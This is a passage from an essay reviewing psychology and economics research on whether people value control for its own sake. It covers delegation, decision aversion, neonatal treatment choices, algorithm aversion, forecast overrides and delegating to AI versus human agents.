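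A trial avoids these problems by randomly assigning who gets more control. Berkman, Kelly and colleagues (2023) analysed one in *Employee Cardiometabolic Risk Following a Cluster-Randomized Workplace Intervention*. Some workplaces in an IT firm and a chain of nursing homes gave employees more control over their schedules and trained supervisors to be more supportive, while others carried on as usual. The researchers had many workplaces to assign, whereas Langer and Rodin had only two floors.

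A year later, employees' overall risk of heart disease, based on measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, was no lower in the workplaces that had changed. It did fall among employees who started with a higher risk, but the trial combined control with support, so either could have caused the fall. The cohort studies therefore suggest that control at work has a small effect on heart disease, but the best experiment leaves it uncertain whether the effect exists for most people.

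### Good for people, or wanted by them?

None of these studies measured what anyone would give up for control. The residents in Connecticut didn't choose between the two floors, and Schulz's residents couldn't accept shorter visits in exchange for the right to schedule them. Even if every health finding were correct, residents might want control only for its health benefits.

Self-determination theory claims that autonomy is a basic need. This can link the health evidence to the third claim, since one sign of a need is that people do badly without it. If people who lose control become ill or passive, that supports the view that control is fundamentally good for them, whatever they say they want. But people also do badly without vitamin D, and nobody thinks they value it for its own sake. The harm shows that control is useful. We need other evidence to show that people would still want control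 if losing it did them no harm.

Someone may also be convinced that her actions shape her life, and perhaps be healthier for it, without wanting to make more decisions. As described earlier, Freundt and colleagues found no link between locus of control and what people paid to choose between lotteries.

The health research does bear on people's reflective attitudes, because a person would want to consider how control affects her health. Someone who gave up most of the decisions in her life because she saw no use in making them might reconsider if she learned that this would make her ill. Present evidence gives her reason to be cautious about losing control over her work or daily routine, especially in stressful conditions, but little reason to worry about her health when she lets somebody else decide a minor matter.

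More control doesn't suit everyone. Ten years after the first nursing-home paper, Rodin still argued in her review *Aging and Health* (1986) that restricting older people's control harms their health. But she also noted that as people age, they differ more in how much control they want, and that having more control sometimes brings stress, worry and self-blame.

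## When people prefer not to choose

People who have to make a terrible decision are particularly at risk of blaming themselves. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborns had died after life support was withdrawn or limited. Parents in the United States had made that decision themselves, while doctors had made it for parents in France.

Botti and colleagues analysed interviews with nine American and ten French families, whom researchers had contacted two to three months after their child's death. American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt, and most seemed less distressed. But most of the Americans were also satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, and some of the French parents were upset that the doctors had left them out. Parents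 in both countries wanted to know what was happening.

The interviews can't show that deciding caused the extra distress, because the hospitals differed in other ways. French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, and American parents dealt with more staff changes. The American parents may also have had less choice than they thought, since doctors often offered to withdraw treatment when a baby was already dying.

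### The same decision in the laboratory

To remove these differences, Botti and colleagues asked students at Cornell University to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. If treatment stopped, Julie would die. If it continued, she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe brain damage. Some students made the decision, while others read that the doctors had made it.

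The students then rated their negative feelings from 1 to 9. On the same scale, those who had decided rated how much they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, and the others rated how much they would rather have decided themselves.

| Experiment | Negative feelings: student decided / doctors decided | Wish for the other arrangement: student decided / doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
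| First (177 students) | 7.35 / 6.61 | 2.74 / 4.76 |
| Second (146 students) | 6.97 / 6.25 | 3.18 / 5.94 |
| Third (145 students), no recommendation | 7.42 / 6.40 | 3.75 / 6.78 (both versions together) |
| Third, doctors recommend withdrawal | 6.81 / 6.89 | |

Students who made the decision generally felt worse than those whose doctors decided, but they had little wish to hand it to the doctors. The students whose doctors decided had a stronger wish to decide for themselves. So people can dislike making a decision and still want the right to make it.

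Doubt about the right answer doesn't seem to explain the distress. In the first experiment, students who decided were more confident that the best decision was made than students whose doctors decided. A third group, whose doctors never mentioned that treatment could continue, felt as bad as those who decided (7.53), so being spared the decision didn't help students who weren't told about that option.

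The second experiment is less convincing because many of the students being compared imagined different outcomes for Julie as well as different decision-makers. The doctors always continued treatment, whereas most students who made the decision themselves chose to stop it.

Botti and colleagues suggest that a clear recommendation could relieve parents of guilt without taking away their right to decide. In the third experiment, the gap in distress between the students who decided and the others disappeared when the doctors said nothing else could be done. However, the students who decided felt only somewhat better with the recommendation, and the gap closed partly because the others felt somewhat worse.

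The wish to keep such a decision isn't clear evidence of intrinsic value either. Parents may think they know better than a doctor what kind of life they would want for their child, which is an instrumental reason to decide themselves. They may also believe that good parents don't leave such decisions to others.

### Decision aversion

In *Psychological Determinants of Decision Attitude*, Beattie and colleagues (1994) defined attitudes toward choosing in a way that excludes the instrumental reason to choose, which is to get a better outcome. They called a person decision averse if she would rather receive the better of two options than choose between them, and decision seeking if she would rather choose, even though choosing can't get her anything better.

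In the earlier notation, receiving the better option $x$ without choosing it is worth $U(x)$, and choosing it is worth $U(x) + d$. $B$ is zero, so $d$ is negative under decision aversion and positive under decision seeking.

Suppose a grandmother has one ring and two granddaughters. She knows which one she would give it to, but would be relieved to find that her late husband's will had already left it to that granddaughter. The same granddaughter gets the ring either way, but the will saves the grandmother from having to choose.

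In hypothetical scenarios, Beattie and colleagues found that people sometimes wanted to make a decision and sometimes wanted to avoid it. Participants' explanations, and the effects of changing the scenarios, suggested that they avoided decisions because they expected regret, feared blame or wanted to treat people equally. Their wish for people to run their own lives apparently made them want to make their own decisions but reluctant to make other people's. Someone who refuses to decide for another person may therefore do so because she values control and thinks the other person should have it.

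### Letting someone else pick

In *Delegating Decisions* (2017), Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams studied more ordinary decisions. Participants could choose for themselves or ask somebody else to choose, and the researchers varied how difficult the choice was. The decisions about earphones and jelly beans involved real products, but participants only imagined the other decisions.

| Decision | Delegate | What made it difficult | Delegated when easy | Delegated when difficult |
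|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep (366 people) | Experimenter | Two similar pairs | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste (200) | Experimenter | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery after an accident (296) | Doctor | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor (815) | Current doctor | Each option better in one important way | 29% | 44% |
| Film to rent (202) | Friend who hasn't seen either film | Two films ranked close together | 30% | 54% |
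| Film to rent (201) | Friend who has seen both films | Two films ranked close together | 57% | 79% |

People delegated more when the choice was difficult, although the jelly-bean result narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also more willing to delegate to a friend who had seen the films. But more than half of participants would let a friend who knew nothing about the films pick between two they liked about equally. In the experiment about doctors, it made no difference whether the choice was binding for a year or easy to reverse, so people weren't just delegating decisions that seemed trivial.

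Even so, most people chose their own earphones and jelly beans. Some of the effect of difficulty would be expected even if people cared only about results. If two films are worth 8 and 7 to someone and her friend picks at random, $B$ is 0.50, but if they are worth 8 and 3, $B$ is 2.50. Someone with a $d$ of −1 would delegate the first choice and keep the second, even if she finds both equally unpleasant.

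The surgery experiment avoids this problem because the treatments were the same in both versions. Jargon may have made people pay less attention, and fewer of those who read it could answer questions about the scenario afterwards. But among people who answered every question correctly, 38% of those who read jargon delegated, compared with 14% of those who didn't.

### Is it regret?

Steffel and Williams argue that people delegate to avoid responsibility for a bad choice. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined getting an ice cream they didn't like. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if they had asked the server to pick.

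In a further experiment by Steffel and Williams, 823 people said how much they would want the server to choose, and how much regret and disappointment they would expect if they chose badly. Regret involves blaming oneself for the choice, unlike disappointment that things turned out worse than hoped. Expected regret directly predicted how much people wanted the server to choose, but expected disappointment did not.

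But regret explained very little of the effect of difficulty. Difficult choices raised the wish to delegate by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, an estimated 0.18 to 0.41 points came from difficulty alone, and 0.04 points or less came from each of the two routes through regret. Effort, or having less to lose by letting someone else choose between similar flavours, probably mattered more.

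Bad options didn't increase delegation in these experiments. When 590 people could also leave without ice cream, 38% delegated if the flavours were appealing and 36% if they weren't. The share who left without any was 1% with appealing flavours and 9% with unappealing ones. In the previous experiment, 823 people couldn't leave, and unappealing flavours didn't noticeably increase delegation there either. A disappointing ice cream is a trivial loss, so these results may not apply to decisions like those in intensive care.

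People may also dislike being left out of a choice altogether. Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam (2017), in *’Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all*, gave participants several risky options and a safe one that paid nothing. More people took a risk when the safe option was described as watching the results without choosing.

People readily delegated here, whereas students in the hospital scenarios wanted to keep the decision. Steffel and Williams suggest that it matters whether people can choose to delegate. Botti and colleagues assigned their participants to one arrangement or the other, so those whose doctors decided had not chosen to delegate. Someone who asks a waiter to pick her dinner gives up a choice, but she uses her decision right to do so, and she might still be annoyed if the waiter picked without asking.

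### Passing on the blame

Blame matters most when a decision affects somebody else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham on decisions such as choosing hotels and ordering meals. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves.

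According to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), participants in experiments delegated only to people of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the result. They avoided delegating to subordinates because they expected to take the blame anyway. Delegating to a subordinate would have saved them just as much effort, so these participants seem to have wanted mainly to avoid responsibility.

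People may also prefer to let a coin decide, especially when the choice affects someone else. In a 2013 experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, participants could keep €7.50 for themselves, have themselves and another person get €5 each, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin. When the options were money and a mug, both for themselves, only 6% chose the coin.

### Letting the doctor decide

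In surveys by Degner and Sloan (1992) and by Levinson and colleagues (2005), many people wanted doctors to make the final decision about treatment. This preference is weak evidence against an intrinsic value of control, because doctors usually know much more about the treatments. $B$ can then be negative, so a patient who values control may still sensibly delegate.

Steffel and Williams cite research in which patients who feared making the wrong decision were more likely to want their doctors to decide. According to *Facilitating patient centred decisions about serious illness care*, how involved patients want to be can also change during a serious illness. A patient's preference when she is well may therefore be a poor guide to what she will want when she is ill, and vice versa.

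Surveys could separate these motives by asking patients to suppose that they and the doctor would pick the same treatment, then asking who should decide. That would make $B$ zero, as in the scenarios by Beattie and colleagues.

### Paying for a coin toss

The previous experiments involved another person or a painful decision, but some people avoid choosing even when neither is present. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 29% of participants paid to have a random device choose between lotteries for them. At first sight, they seem to have placed a negative value on choosing.

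Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also asked participants the same question several times in a row and told them it would repeat. A large majority still changed their answers. When Agranov, Healy and Nielsen repeated questions twenty times in four kinds of decision, 52% of people mixed their answers in all four, while 17% never did. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, participants compared a fixed option with a series of others and could ask for a random pick. Most asked for one in most questions, even when the value of the other option varied widely.

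Researchers disagree about why people mix between options instead of always choosing the same one. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that neither difficult questions nor a heavy mental load could explain the changing answers. People mixed when the most noticeable features of the lotteries favored different lotteries, for example when the lotteries differed in the chances of very good and very bad results. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) attributes most mixing to choices that vary from one moment to the next, and only a little to a genuine liking for mixtures or an inability to compare the options.

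None of these explanations requires people to dislike control. Someone who picks lottery A twelve times and lottery B eight times has made all twenty decisions herself. Someone who pays for a coin toss comes closer to giving up a choice, but she may want the mixture because it spreads her bets. The 27.1% described earlier, who paid to have a stranger pick between equally good lotteries, are better evidence of a negative $d$, although some of them may have liked the mixture too.

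### When a mother chooses

Research on culture provides some of the strongest reasons to doubt that people everywhere like to choose. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) compared Anglo American and Asian American children who either chose an activity themselves or had it chosen by someone else, such as their mother. Anglo American children were less motivated when anyone else chose for them, while Asian American children were most motivated when a trusted authority figure or peer made the choice.

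This is evidence that choosing for oneself doesn't motivate everyone equally, but the researchers measured children's interest in the activity, not what they would give up to choose it themselves. A child might work harder on a puzzle his mother picked because he wants to please her, even if he would have preferred to pick it himself.

In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar propose that people in cultures that stress independence see the individual as the one who acts, while people in cultures that stress interdependence more often see the group as acting. This explanation is more compatible with the idea that everyone values control. A child who thinks of his mother's decision as partly his own may not feel that he has lost control, but he might object as strongly as anyone else if a stranger decided for him.

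Choosing may also mean different things in different places. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies of middle-class Indians and North Americans, in which the North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely. People who see a choice as self-expression lose more by giving it up than those who see it as a way to meet other people's expectations.

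In the delegation game, which measured the monetary value people place on control, Japanese principals also valued the decision right, though less when the delegate was a person than when it was a program. The preference therefore isn't confined to the West. Freundt and Herz also found large differences between nine countries, which makes it risky to generalise from American students to everyone else.

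### Too many jams

Critics of choice often cite choice overload, the finding that having many options can leave people less willing to buy anything and less satisfied with what they pick. In Iyengar and Lepper's *When choice is demotivating* (2000), people with many options found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. But in a 2010 meta-analysis, Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect close to zero. Chernev and colleagues argued in 2015 that overload does occur when, for example, the options are complex or people don't know what they want.

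Disliking a large menu is also different from disliking the right to choose. A shopper overwhelmed by thirty teas may want a choice of six rather than a shop assistant who chooses for her. Steffel and Williams tested how a salesperson's offer of help affects willingness to buy. Among the 132 students they analysed, without this offer, 64% would buy a tea from a range of six and only 37% from a range of thirty. With it, 61% would buy from the small range and 86% from the large one. The students still decided whether to ask for help and which teas the salesperson should consider, so they kept most of the control.

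### Outweighed or absent?

People are most willing to hand over decisions when the delegate knows more, when choosing is hard work and when they might take the blame. In the ice-cream experiments, bad options alone made no clear difference. These findings could mean that control has no intrinsic value in such cases, or that it has some value but other things outweigh it.

To separate these views, it helps to split $d$ into the appeal of deciding, $a$, the expected regret and blame, $r$, and the effort, $e$:

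$$d = a - r - e.$$

Suppose deciding is worth 2 to someone in any situation, so $a$ is 2. For dinner, $r$ might be 0.20 and $e$ 0.30, so $d$ is 2 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 1.50 and she wants to choose. For life support, $r$ might be 6 and $e$ 1, so $d$ is 2 − 6 − 1 = −5 and she would rather somebody else decided, even though $a$ hasn't changed. An experimenter who sees only that she delegates the decision about life support can't tell whether $a$ is 2 or zero.

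Several results suggest that other concerns often outweigh the value people place on control. In the free-choice experiments by Munuera and colleagues, most of the people who worried about picking the worse image still seemed to like choosing. Students in the hospital scenarios disliked deciding but mostly didn't want the doctors to take over. People were also reluctant to delegate to subordinates, which we wouldn't expect if they simply disliked deciding.

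But $a$ may well be close to zero for some people and some choices. When Klusowski and colleagues offered people a blind pick among chocolates, most preferred to receive one at random, although picking took almost no effort and nobody would have blamed them for the result. In Leotti and Delgado's brain-imaging experiment, people did not, on average, prefer choice cues to no-choice cues when they stood to lose money, though regret may explain that.

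To test whether people delegate choices to avoid regret, an experimenter could promise them that they would never learn how the rejected option would have turned out. This would remove much of the regret without changing the decision. If people who had wanted to delegate then kept the choice, regret had probably been outweighing their desire for control. If they still paid someone else to choose between options they liked equally, and choosing took no effort, it would be hard to argue that they valued control at all in that case.

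## Forecasting algorithms that people may adjust

In most of the experiments so far, participants either made a decision or let somebody else make it. Outside the laboratory, people often delegate a decision but keep the power to change or reverse it. For example, a driver follows her satnav until she disagrees with it. If people value control for its own sake, even limited power to change the decision might make them more willing to delegate. Psychologists have tested this with forecasting algorithms.

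### Aversion and appreciation

Simple statistical formulas usually predict things like exam results and illness better than people do, yet many people prefer human forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their five experiments, 361 people used application data to predict how well business-school students had done. Some first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the real results, some saw how their own forecasts compared, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's.

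People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The same thing happened when the human forecaster was another participant, so a wish to keep control can't be the whole explanation.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern. When ordinary people estimated quantities in a picture or forecast the popularity of songs, they followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. But the effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The two findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because people who take advice still make the final estimate.

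Both sets of experiments concern fairly simple statistical forecasts, so as evidence about machines they are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for studying overrides, because experimenters can measure exactly how much a person changes a forecast and whether the change improves it.

### Two percentiles of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and learned that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

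Before they started, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. In the laboratory, participants earned $5 if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error. Online, the top bonus was 50 cents and fell in steps of 10 cents.

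| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model | Average change per forecast by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (288 people) | None | 32% | – |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 |
| Laboratory | Any size, but only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Online (816 people) | None | 47% | – |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.0 |
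| Online | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.6 |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.3 |

(A fourth laboratory group saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely. They didn't have to choose between the model and themselves, so they have no row in the table.)

In the online experiment, letting participants make small changes to the model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points. Raising the limit on changes from 2 to 10 percentiles added only another 3 points, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 12. Participants had typed a sentence stating their limit, so they can't have missed it.

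Suppose a participant expects to earn 10 cents more with the model but values making her own forecasts at 15 cents. She rejects a model she can't change. If being able to change it slightly gives her a feeling of control worth 8 cents, she gives up only 7 cents' worth of control by choosing the model, so she accepts it. On this reading, people value having some say, and a very small say provides much of that value.

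### Correcting errors or avoiding regret

Participants may instead have wanted an override because they expected it to improve their forecasts. If so, they should have cared about its size. Suppose a participant changes every forecast by the full limit, $k$, and moves it in the right direction with probability $q$. As long as the model is off by more than $k$, her changes reduce the average error by

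$$k\,(2q-1).$$

If a participant adjusts forecasts in the right direction 60% of the time, a 2-percentile limit reduces her error by 0.4 percentiles, which was worth less than a cent online. A 10-percentile limit could reduce it by up to 2 percentiles, worth about 4 cents, so the larger limit should have been much more attractive. A 2-percentile limit is also useless for correcting large errors, such as a forecast 40 percentiles too low.

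Participants' adjustments also don't fit this explanation very well. Those with a 10-percentile limit changed forecasts by 5 percentiles on average, so people with a 2-percentile limit should usually have wanted to change them by more than they were allowed to. But they changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

Even so, the results don't rule out that people wanted to adjust the forecasts because they expected to improve them. Each participant saw only one limit on adjustments, and it is hard to judge whether two percentiles is a lot without something to compare it with. People may have assumed they could fix a bad forecast and not worked out how much they could change it. They may also have inferred from being allowed to make changes that the researchers expected those changes to help.

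Anticipated regret could also produce the same results. A participant who commits to a fixed formula may imagine watching it make an obvious mistake. If she can adjust its forecasts, she can tell herself that she did what she could. How much she can adjust them would matter little to her, because she wants the option to protect herself from blame.

People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In another experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles. This raised the share who chose the algorithm over their own forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts over their own from 21% to 41%. Participants may have valued control for its own sake, but they may also have wanted to correct errors, because they knew that both the algorithm and the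 other person made them.

An experiment could separate these motives by letting some participants adjust the model's forecasts themselves and having an equally skilled stranger adjust them for the others. If people only wanted errors corrected, they would pay the same for either arrangement.

A stricter test could use the equally good lotteries from the experiment by Freundt and colleagues. An algorithm would pick one of the two lotteries, and the participant would say what she would pay for the right to reverse its pick. $B$ would then be zero, and she would have little to regret if she knew she would never learn the rejected lottery's result. To test whether the amount of control matters, the experimenters could offer her rights side by side that take effect 10%, 50% or 100% of the time.

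### What an override does to accuracy

Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts did better in both experiments, mainly because more of them used the model. Whether an override improves accuracy overall depends on how many extra people it persuades to use the model and how much damage they do with it. If a share $s$ of people use the model, the average error is

$$s\,(E_m + h) + (1-s)\,E_o,$$

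where $E_m$ is the model's own error, $h$ is the harm people do by adjusting it, and $E_o$ is the error of people who forecast alone.

In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts and chose their method for the second round. The average error in that round was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely, and 24.5 for those who forecast without it. Because people chose their own method, some of these differences may reflect differences between the people rather than the methods.

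If 47% of people accept a fixed model, as in the online experiment, the average error is 21.5. If 70% accept a model with a limited override, the average error falls to 19.9. But if 70% accept a model that they can adjust freely, it is 21.5 again, because their adjustments add as much error as the wider use of the model removes.

An earlier draft of Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,040 participants forecast airline passenger numbers. Of those who could overrule the model without limit on half of their forecasts, 77% chose to use it, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change it. But the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

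If people would use the model anyway, letting them override it helps only if their changes improve the forecasts. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, using the same maths-test task. Participants chose between forecasts from the model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the forecasts they received, while the other could change them as much as they liked.

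The changes made the forecasts less accurate. Participants were also less likely to change a forecast when it was badly wrong than when it was nearly right, and their changes to bad forecasts tended to be smaller. They received no feedback, so they could not learn which forecasts needed changing. Even so, the vast majority thought a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

Sele and Chugunova also report that the override made the algorithm more popular. Participants chose it over the other person 66% of the time when they couldn't change the forecasts and 73% when they could. This increase is hard to attribute to an intrinsic value of control, because participants in the second group could change the forecasts whichever source they chose, so any such value should have made both sources more attractive. Perhaps people worry that an algorithm will make a mistake no human would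 make, and want to be able to catch it.

The increase is also less certain than the reported $p$ of 0.01 suggests. That value is about what one would get by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, but each participant made four. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.5, $p$ would be about 0.11. Sele and Chugunova found the same result after controlling for participants' characteristics, but such controls don't by themselves account for this correlation.

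### Does it help to see how the model works?

If people want an override because they can't tell when a formula will go wrong, showing them how it works might be a substitute. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. The researchers varied whether participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions and whether they could change those predictions.

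As in the earlier experiments, more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, here by up to 50 bikes. The graphs had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. This suggests that people want more than an explanation, though a small benefit from the graphs would be easy to miss in a sample this size.

Bohlen and colleagues also note that 68 people made better predictions than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. They conclude that people can sometimes spot and correct a model's mistakes. But somebody who makes small random changes to a model's predictions will beat it almost half the time by luck. At most 188 people in this experiment could both see the predictions and change them, so 67 is no more than luck would produce.

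People with the final say may also be poor at recognising bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. They found that incorrect support affected participants' judgements.

Letting people choose the forecasting model may do less damage than letting them adjust its forecasts. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who have this choice are more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst.

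### Who controls the air conditioning?

None of these experiments measured how much people would pay for the ability to override an algorithm. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, measured what people would pay to avoid a risk of losing control. Some American electricity companies pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners when power is scarce, but the average participation rate across 32 such programmes was only 9.4%. Korting wanted to know whether people demand extra compensation for giving up control.

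She designed a laboratory version in which 180 Cornell students searched for hidden words and earned $1 for each one they found. They had 30 seconds but could pay to have 60. On average, they found 3.6 words in 30 seconds and 7.3 in 60, and were willing to pay $2.66 for the extra time.

Korting then offered them a lottery. Each student had an 80% chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being able to buy it at any price, just as a household can't use its air conditioner when the company switches it off. Each student stated the highest fixed price for the extra time that she would prefer to the lottery.

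If $p$ is the chance of losing control and $W$ is what the extra time is worth to a student, a risk-neutral student who cares only about results should state

$$(1-p) \times 1.25 + p\,W.$$

For the average student, this is $0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 2.66$, or $1.53. A higher answer means she would pay extra to avoid the risk of losing control. People often give small chances too much weight, which would also raise their answers, so Korting adjusted her prediction for this.

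| Lottery | Average control premium | Premium relative to the predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing control | $0.29 | 17% |
| 40% chance of losing control | $0.53 | 32% |
| 20% chance, with stakes doubled | $0.59 | 21% |

76% of students had a positive average premium across the three lotteries. The premium in dollars was roughly proportional to both the chance of losing control and the stakes.

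This seems to conflict with the finding that people hardly cared how far they could adjust a forecast, but the two studies differ in design and in the kind of control they offered. Korting's students each priced all three lotteries, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants each saw only one limit, and people may respond to the amount of control only when they can compare different amounts. Also, a student who lost the lottery couldn't buy the extra time at all, while a forecaster with a 2-percentile limit could still adjust the forecast slightly.

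The proportional pattern could also arise if students understated what the extra time was worth to them. The apparent premium would then be $p$ times the understatement, so it would double when the chance of losing control doubled. It would also double when the stakes doubled, if the understatement doubled with them. When Korting asked again after several other questions, the average value students gave for the extra time had risen from $2.66 to $2.89. Using the later figure reduces the premium from 32% to 22% for the higher chance of losing control, and from 21% to 12% for the higher stakes.

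Korting also ran a version in which the unlucky students could still buy the extra time, but at a higher price. Students who valued the extra time at more than this price would buy it either way, so they had no control to lose. These students nevertheless stated prices 8% above the prediction. Subtracting this from the basic premium leaves 9%, which Korting treats as a lower bound.

She excluded another 137 participants under rules she had registered in advance, such as for failing attention checks or giving inconsistent answers. These exclusions make the remaining answers more reliable, but the 76% may not apply to people who find such questions confusing.

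### Holding an override and using it

If people value an override for its own sake, they should want one even when they don't expect to use it. In the noise experiments described earlier, people benefited from an off-switch that they mostly didn't use. The forecasting experiments are much less informative about unused overrides, because participants used theirs often. In the laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could overrule the model on ten forecasts did so on an average of 8.5, and 39% used all ten.

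Korting came closer to testing an unused override. She asked students to imagine choosing between the lottery in which they might be unable to buy the extra time and one in which they might be offered it for 2 cents more than the most they had said they would pay. A student who stuck to her stated limit would get the same result from both lotteries, but 70% preferred the second. Many said they liked having the option, even at an unattractive price.

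However, this choice was hypothetical, and 2 cents is a small margin given that the average valuation moved by 23 cents during the experiment. Some students may have thought they would buy the extra time. When real money was at stake, the difference between the two kinds of lottery quickly disappeared as the high price rose above what students were willing to pay. They seem to have placed little value on an option they were sure not to use.

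Some people give up the right to adjust a model's forecasts even when they could keep it without penalty. In the two-round experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 30% of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round chose to use the model unchanged in the second. Only 12% of those who had to use the model unchanged in the first round chose to do so again.

This suggests that some people become more willing to let the model decide once they have tried overriding it. But the 30% may not have disliked control, since using the model unchanged also saved them the work of forecasting. The people who couldn't adjust the model also made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had less chance to find out how hard the task was.

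## Handing decisions to an AI instead of a person

In the forecasting experiments, people wanted to adjust both an algorithm's forecasts and another person's, so their reluctance to delegate can't be entirely due to distrust of machines. A more direct test is to offer the same people both an AI and a human delegate and compare how much they use each.

### One participant, two delegates

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran this test in two laboratory experiments with real money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant decided separately how much to delegate to an AI and to a person. In both experiments, participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person.

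Distrust of algorithms alone cannot explain why people also did not make full use of the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore suggest that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for deciding oneself. If so, a firm that wants its staff to use an algorithm should address their worries about losing control as well as build their trust.

Participants under-delegated in both the hiring and forecasting tasks. In hiring, a participant might keep the decision because she likes having power over other people. Forecasting offers no such power, so that motive can't explain the under-delegation there.

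It is less clear why the AI was more popular than the person. Participants may have expected it to be more accurate. They may also have minded less when a machine decided for them, just as people in the lottery experiment paid less to avoid a coin toss than to avoid a stranger's pick. By contrast, principals in the delegation game were no more willing to delegate to a program than to a person. But that program chose its effort at random, so they had no reason to think it was good at the job.

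Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, also found that people were generally more willing to delegate a search to a virtual assistant than to a human with identical characteristics. The preference for an artificial delegate therefore extends beyond hiring and forecasting.

### Could it just be overconfidence?

Overconfident people would also turn down both delegates, even if they placed no value on control. Let $m$ be what a participant's own decisions are really worth, $o$ the amount by which she overrates them, and $q$ what the delegate's decisions are worth, which we can assume she knows. If delegating is free, she keeps the decision when

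$$m + o + d > q.$$

Someone who overestimates the value of her decisions by €1.50 and doesn't value control for its own sake therefore acts just like someone who judges her decisions accurately and values control itself at €1.50 ($d$ = €1.50).

Adding a second delegate doesn't separate these two cases, because her overconfidence concerns her own ability and so makes the AI and the human look worse by the same amount. Comparing how often she uses each can show which one she prefers, but not why she turns both down.

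Telling participants how well the delegates perform corrects $q$ but not $o$. Someone who hears that an AI is better than most people at picking candidates may still believe that she is better than the AI. The information rules out overconfidence only if she accepts that the AI is better than she is.

The shapes experiments by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues better support a general preference for control. People delegated too rarely whether they thought the advisers were algorithms or humans, and overconfidence explained little of their reluctance.

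So some of the underuse in the hiring and forecasting experiments plausibly reflects a wish to decide. The share could be smaller than in the shapes experiments, though, because people have much more room to overrate their own judgement in hiring and forecasting.

### A price list for giving up control

In an earlier experiment, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, 2024) developed a way to measure how much people dislike ceding control to an algorithm. They gave participants a menu of choices with different financial rewards for ceding control. The reward at which a participant starts to prefer the algorithm shows how strong her aversion is.

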